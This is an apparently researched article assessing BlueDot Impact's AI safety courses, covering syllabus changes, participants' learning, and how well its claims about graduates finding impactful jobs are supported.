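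The sessions moved from methods of training and supervising AI systems to research on their internal workings, then to technical approaches to governance. According to BlueDot Impact's syllabus, the last learning session was about contributing to the field.

For the June course, BlueDot Impact removed the introductory week on machine learning, which had no discussion and confused people, and moved the essential parts into the first session. It added a session on making models resistant to attacks, removing dangerous knowledge from them, and limiting the harm a model could do even if it were working against its developers. The last topic, known as AI control, had been in the governance session.

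The biggest changes were to the projects. In March, BlueDot had moved participants into new groups by project topic, thinking they could help each other more. Many found this disruptive. One facilitator reported that participants had bonded in their old groups and were much less engaged in the new ones. In June, participants stayed in their original groups. They also received templates for planning and writing up a project, examples from the March round, and regular prompts to set themselves goals.

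BlueDot made all these changes at once, so it could not tell which had helped. Jones ruled out only one explanation, an experiment in giving participants feedback on their projects.

### BlueDot's verdict on what people learned

Jones judged the June course against its three aims. On motivation, it was doing "an okay, but not excellent, job". Participants often failed to grasp the scale of catastrophic risks, or misunderstood which parts of AI safety BlueDot thought they should work on. The projects were supposed to correct this but did not do it well enough.

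Jones reached the same verdict on skills. BlueDot wanted participants to get better at critical thinking, writing and telling good research ideas from bad ones. They did get better at judging research ideas, but most went from "poor" to "okay". Writing was only slightly better than in March. Jones wondered whether BlueDot was the right organisation to teach such general skills, but hiring managers had said that applicants lacked them.

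Participants did best on knowledge, which Jones thought they picked up very well. BlueDot Impact had asked some of them to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback about eight weeks after they studied it. Most could explain that people rate a model's answers and that developers use the ratings to train the model to give more answers like the ones people prefer. They also knew the drawback, that people may prefer a pleasant or convincing answer that is wrong. Few could describe the step in between, where developers train a second model to predict the ratings.

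BlueDot also invited dropouts to these interviews, but none replied. The results therefore describe people who were still on the course after about ten weeks, who probably learned more than the average participant.

The strongest claim in the 2022 study concerns 20 people who had shown no interest in an AI safety career and then took one up. In 2024, when the course was much more developed, BlueDot thought that motivating people was one of the things it did less well. Both could be true, since a course can change a few people's plans without affecting most of the others. But BlueDot's view is a reason not to assume that the improved course changed more careers than the old one.

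### Nothing comparable since

BlueDot does not appear to have published another follow-up like the 2022 study, or a course review as detailed as those of 2024. BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) lists career stories, participants' projects and advice to applicants from the first half of the year. The posts BlueDot listed from then until 11 November cover subjects such as its principles, its expenses policy and how to facilitate a discussion. The page for BlueDot's *Context Week* describes what its 24 participants did but not what came of it. BlueDot says on its homepage that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but does not explain there how it calculated this.

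The older results are a poor guide to the current courses. The alignment course took about three months in 2023 and 2024, while its closest successor, Technical AI Safety, can be finished in six days. The new syllabus also covers more of how companies work in practice. In the unit on detecting danger, participants study how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta tests its models.

BlueDot has also changed how it finds participants. It relied entirely on word of mouth until 2023, so people on the 2022 course had probably heard of it from someone already interested in AI safety. Advertising reaches a wider audience, but those people may not do as well. In March 2024, nobody who came through LinkedIn advertisements submitted a high-quality project, though BlueDot had accepted only a few of them. By June, according to Jones, LinkedIn advertising cost about £228 per accepted applicant, around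 half of what BlueDot had spent per student on the entire 2022 course.

A simple before-and-after count would be even harder to interpret now. In April 2026, BlueDot Impact told applicants for AGI Strategy that it wanted people who were "already taking action", for example by applying for jobs or going to events. Many such people would find work in the field without a course. But BlueDot was rejecting more than half of the applicants for AGI Strategy and about 75% of those for Frontier AI Governance, so it has a much larger comparison group than the 108 of 2022. A useful comparison would be limited to applicants who nearly got in, because BlueDot thought most of the rejected governance applicants had picked the wrong course.

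## How well supported are the later claims about graduates' jobs?

BlueDot Impact has made two broader claims about graduates' jobs since it followed up its 2022 course. In mid-2025, it wrote that it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 graduates were working in "high-impact jobs". By November 2026, it was claiming on its homepage that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months of completing a course".

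BlueDot does not define "high-impact" or "impactful" alongside either claim. It also doesn't say how many graduates it counted, how it learned about their jobs or, if it used a survey, how many people replied. In the 2026 audit of 17 training programmes, Thomas-Walters likewise found "no definition of impactful roles, no denominator and no method" for the 25% figure.

### What the figures could mean

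The 2025 figure counts people who held certain jobs at a single point in time, however they got them. Someone who worked at Google DeepMind before taking a course could be one of the 1,000. In its 2022 study, BlueDot left out people who were already in the field, but it does not say whether it did so for the 2025 figure. The 25% should exclude such people because it covers only roles that people got after a course, though BlueDot might count a promotion or a move between employers as a new role.

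A thousand out of 5,000 is 20%, well below the 36% in the 2022 study. Later courses were not necessarily worse, because 3,500 of the 5,000 trained in 2024, according to BlueDot Impact's yearly totals, so most had had little time to change careers. If the 1,300 people from 2022 and 2023 had done as well as the 2022 alignment participants, about 470 of them would have had relevant jobs. The other 530 people with relevant jobs would be 15% of the 2024 group, which is believable.

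The method could still make a big difference. Suppose BlueDot surveyed 1,000 graduates, 300 replied, and 75 of those had found an impactful role. The rate among those who replied would be 25%, but people with good news are more likely to reply, and if nobody else had found a role, the true rate would be 7.5%. These numbers are invented, but low response rates are common. MATS, the research training programme, got replies from 46% of the alumni it surveyed, and it was one of only two programmes in the audit to publish a response rate.

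The two claims might rest on the same data. If 4,000 of the 5,000 people completed their course, 1,000 would be 25% of graduates. This is only a guess, and it would not explain where the six months came from.

It is also unclear what counts as a role. A permanent research job presumably does, and a three-month fellowship or part-time contract might. BlueDot has not said whether living on one of its own career-change grants counts. Some participants were also already successful. In late 2025, BlueDot wrote that its AGI Strategy course had attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million. A founder who then started an AI safety company would count under almost any definition, but would have had an unusually good chance of doing so without the course.

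### Employers and testimonials

BlueDot often supports its claims by naming employers. In Longterm Wiki's copy of the homepage from March 2026, the words "Our 6,000+ alumni work at" introduce company logos, starting with OpenAI's. BlueDot doesn't say how many of the 6,000 work at those companies, and a logo could represent a single employee.

In a profile on Impactpool, BlueDot makes the stronger claim that "hundreds" of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute. That number could include an accountant at Anthropic as well as a researcher trying to make its models safer, and people who joined the company before they took the course.

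Testimonials are more detailed but cover fewer people. BlueDot Impact quotes six graduates on its operations bootcamp page, and two of them credit a course with a specific career step. Matthew Bradbury, a former economist, wrote that the course helped with the move to the UK government's AI directorate. Constantin Weisser wrote that the course played a crucial part in a successful application to MATS. The other four mostly praise the teaching, the community or the confidence they gained.

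On BlueDot Impact's podcast *BlueDot Stories*, Milos Borenovic describes stepping down as a chief executive to work on AI safety and using BlueDot's courses to enter the field. Borenovic now works at Lucid Computing, which builds transparency into AI hardware.

These accounts are good evidence that people can make such moves and that some of them think the course helped. They can't show how often people make them, because BlueDot chooses whom to quote and has little reason to interview someone who gave up after many job applications.

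### Graduates of the governance course

BlueDot does not appear to have published what share of its governance course graduates got jobs, so the evidence consists of individual cases, of which Bradbury's is the clearest. Mishka Nemes, an adviser at the Alan Turing Institute, had already worked on responsible AI in the public sector before taking the course. Nemes praised how BlueDot teaches but did not credit it with a new job.

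Counting graduates in policy jobs would not show whether the governance course led to those jobs, because some people who work in policy took a course on another subject. For example, Sabrina Shih, a policy manager at the Responsible AI Institute, took the alignment course.

The 25% is also a poor measure of whether the governance course achieves its purpose. BlueDot recruits lawyers, diplomats and journalists, many of whom may want to stay in their jobs and handle AI better in them. A diplomat who returns to the same job and negotiates a better agreement on AI would not count as having landed a role. To assess the governance course, BlueDot would need to ask how participants' work had changed as well as where they work.

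### Does the 25% fit the size of the field?

A quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people. BlueDot says on the same homepage that "only a few thousand people" are working to make AI go well. If both figures were right, a large part of the field, perhaps most of it, would have found work there soon after a BlueDot course.

| Who made the estimate | Date | People in the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
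| 80,000 Hours | 2022 | About 300, working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI |
| An analysis that 80,000 Hours cites | 2025 | 1,100 |
| BlueDot | Late 2025 | About 2,000, full-time on AI safety |
| BlueDot's chief executive | October 2026 | Two to three thousand, full-time |

The outside estimates come from 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*. 80,000 Hours thinks 1,100 may be too low, because that figure includes only organisations that call their work AI safety, and puts the real number at a few thousand. It does not explain how it reached this estimate, but repeats it in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*.

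The 2025 claim raises the same problem. A thousand graduates would have been half the field by BlueDot's estimate that year, and about 90% of it by the narrower count. A thousand is also more than the 800 people the field gained between the 2022 and 2025 estimates, though those estimates may not cover the same kinds of work.

BlueDot could be applying the 25% to fewer than 10,000 people. Not all alumni finish their courses. In 2024, roughly 70% of alignment participants attended the last session before projects. If the same share of the 10,000 alumni graduated, there would be 7,000 graduates, and 25% of them would fill 1,750 roles. BlueDot also had only about 6,000 alumni in March 2026, so many graduates have had less than six months to find a role. Counting only those 6,000, with the same completion rate, gives 1,050 roles, close to what BlueDot was already claiming in 2025.

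The roles could also include more than full-time work on AI safety. Some alumni took the biosecurity course and may work on pandemics, and others may have government jobs that are only partly about AI. If fellowships count, 25% is much easier to reach. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026, and BlueDot's chief executive thinks about that many people work full-time in the field.

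So the figures don't have to contradict each other. But a reader of the homepage would probably take the 25% to mean that one in four people who complete a course soon has a proper job in the field, which is hard to believe of all 10,000 alumni.

### The goal of placing 1,000 people

In a job advert from the first half of 2025, BlueDot Impact said it aimed that year to bring AI safety education to millions of people, place 1,000 people in high-impact roles and raise $30 million.

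BlueDot later reported that it raised $25 million in 2025, somewhat short of the goal. But its history for that year has no number for placements, or even for people trained. None of the post titles BlueDot lists from early 2026, or from April to November, suggests a report on the goal.

Judging by BlueDot's totals, placing 1,000 people would probably have been difficult. BlueDot had trained about 4,800 people by the end of 2024, and its published totals by spring 2026 ranged from 6,000 to 7,000, so it trained between 1,200 and 2,200 new people in more than a year. If a quarter of them found roles, BlueDot would have placed 300 to 550. The rest of the 1,000 would have had to come from earlier courses. This is possible, because many of the 3,500 people who trained in 2024 were probably still looking for work in 2025.

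### What a funder's survey found

In the same advert, BlueDot called its courses "the main pathway" from being interested in AI safety to working in it. The best outside evidence comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Asya, who works on its team for bringing talented people into the field, published results from a 2023 survey of 329 people who worked on preventing global catastrophes or seemed likely to. Without prompting, respondents listed the four most important influences on their careers.

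| Influence | Respondents who named it |
| --- | --- |
| A university group | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 |
| Redwood Research's machine-learning bootcamps | 7 |
| SERI MATS, as MATS was then called | 6 |
| The online AGI Safety Fundamentals course | 5 |

Five out of 329 is less than 2%, which is lower than one would expect if the course were the main pathway into the field. But the course was only about two years old, and anyone with an established career by 2023 had probably chosen that career before the course existed. About as few people named MATS and the Redwood bootcamps, which were also new, so the low number may reflect timing more than the quality of the course. The survey is also too old to cover most of the people BlueDot has trained.

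The question was also demanding, because a course could help someone find a job a year sooner and still not be among the four biggest influences on their career. Asya does not report how many respondents had taken the course, and if only ten had, five would be an excellent result.

Coefficient Giving surveyed people it already considered important or promising, partly to evaluate its own grants, and BlueDot is one of the team's biggest grantees. These people may be unusually likely to have taken part in programmes that Coefficient Giving knew and funded. That could inflate the share of respondents (60%) who named something the team was funding. It is less clear whether it would raise or lower the result for one online course.

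The comparison with university groups is the least reliable part, because some of those groups taught the same syllabus. According to Asya, Adam Kaufman joined an AI Safety Fundamentals reading group run by Harvard students. He made close friends there, met a Redwood researcher at a group retreat and later went to work at Redwood. Someone with that history might well name the university group, although BlueDot's predecessor had supplied the course.

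But the friends and the retreat may have mattered more than the reading list. Asya suspects that meeting people at a similar stage, especially in person, often makes someone take a career change seriously after following a subject online in a detached way. If so, BlueDot's online groups may not have the same effect as a student group that uses its material.

### Would employers have hired someone just as good?

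Even a perfect count of graduates' jobs would not show what difference the courses made. The organisers of a course will never know which later steps it caused, Jamie Bernardi argued in 2024, because those who sign up are already interested in the subject. Bernardi ran BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals courses.

Thomas-Walters also asks whether employers would have filled their posts just as well without the course. If a think tank has one vacancy and two equally good candidates, and one gets the job because they took BlueDot's course, the course has helped that graduate. But the think tank would have hired someone just as good anyway, and the field is no bigger. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published anything on how often this happens. The closest example Thomas-Walters found was from 80,000 Hours, which reported 15 cases where its headhunting led an organisation to hire someone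 it wasn't otherwise considering.

How much this matters depends on which jobs are hard to fill. Thomas-Walters cites a review suggesting that the field is short of senior mentors, experienced operations staff and grantmakers, while fellowships produce plenty of junior researchers. BlueDot asked more than ten AI safety organisations about hiring and reported that they most needed "people who can hit the ground running". A mid-career civil servant who joins the field through the governance course may therefore contribute more than another new graduate competing for a research post would.

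One commenter objected to the audit, arguing that competitive programmes save employers work by screening candidates, even if someone equally good would otherwise have got the job. Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking hiring managers what the search would have cost without that screening. The argument applies less to BlueDot than to a fellowship that takes 3% of applicants, but BlueDot also turns many people away.

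Another commenter pointed out that the number of jobs isn't fixed. Some graduates start organisations and hire other people, and it can be hard to tell whether a programme helped someone into an existing job or helped create a new one. This is a good reason not to assume that every placement takes a job from someone else. It is also a reason to count founders separately, which BlueDot could do fairly easily, since it gives some of them grants.

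Thomas-Walters proposes asking employers, when they hire someone, who else was on the final shortlist and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied. The answers would be rough, because nobody knows how the runner-up would have performed, but even 50 answers about BlueDot graduates would be more evidence on this point than BlueDot has published.

### Do funders know more?

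Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that the lack of public evidence doesn't mean nobody has checked. He said that Coefficient Giving has done several very detailed internal studies of MATS that it hasn't published, and has probably done the same for its other large grantees. Kidd also thought that Coefficient Giving's staff might judge impact better than an independent evaluator, because the job requires a detailed understanding of AI safety.

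This is plausible, because a grantmaker about to recommend more than $25 million for BlueDot could ask for the data behind its job figures and would have good reason to. But Kidd was only guessing about grantees other than MATS. Another commenter objected that a grantmaker looks for the best available grant, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. BlueDot could be the best option even if most of its graduates would have found their jobs anyway.

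Private studies also don't help someone deciding whether to spend 40 hours on a course. A commenter who had worked on cost-effectiveness estimates for Manifund, another funder, wanted Coefficient Giving to publish its analyses of grants above $10 million, even if they were rough.

Training programmes can publish more themselves. In response to the audit, ML4Good, which also trains people in AI safety, released its impact assessment, which it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment included the survey's response rate, an attempt to account for people who hadn't replied, and the full cost per outcome. ML4Good had no comparison group either, but said it would aim to have one for its next cohort.
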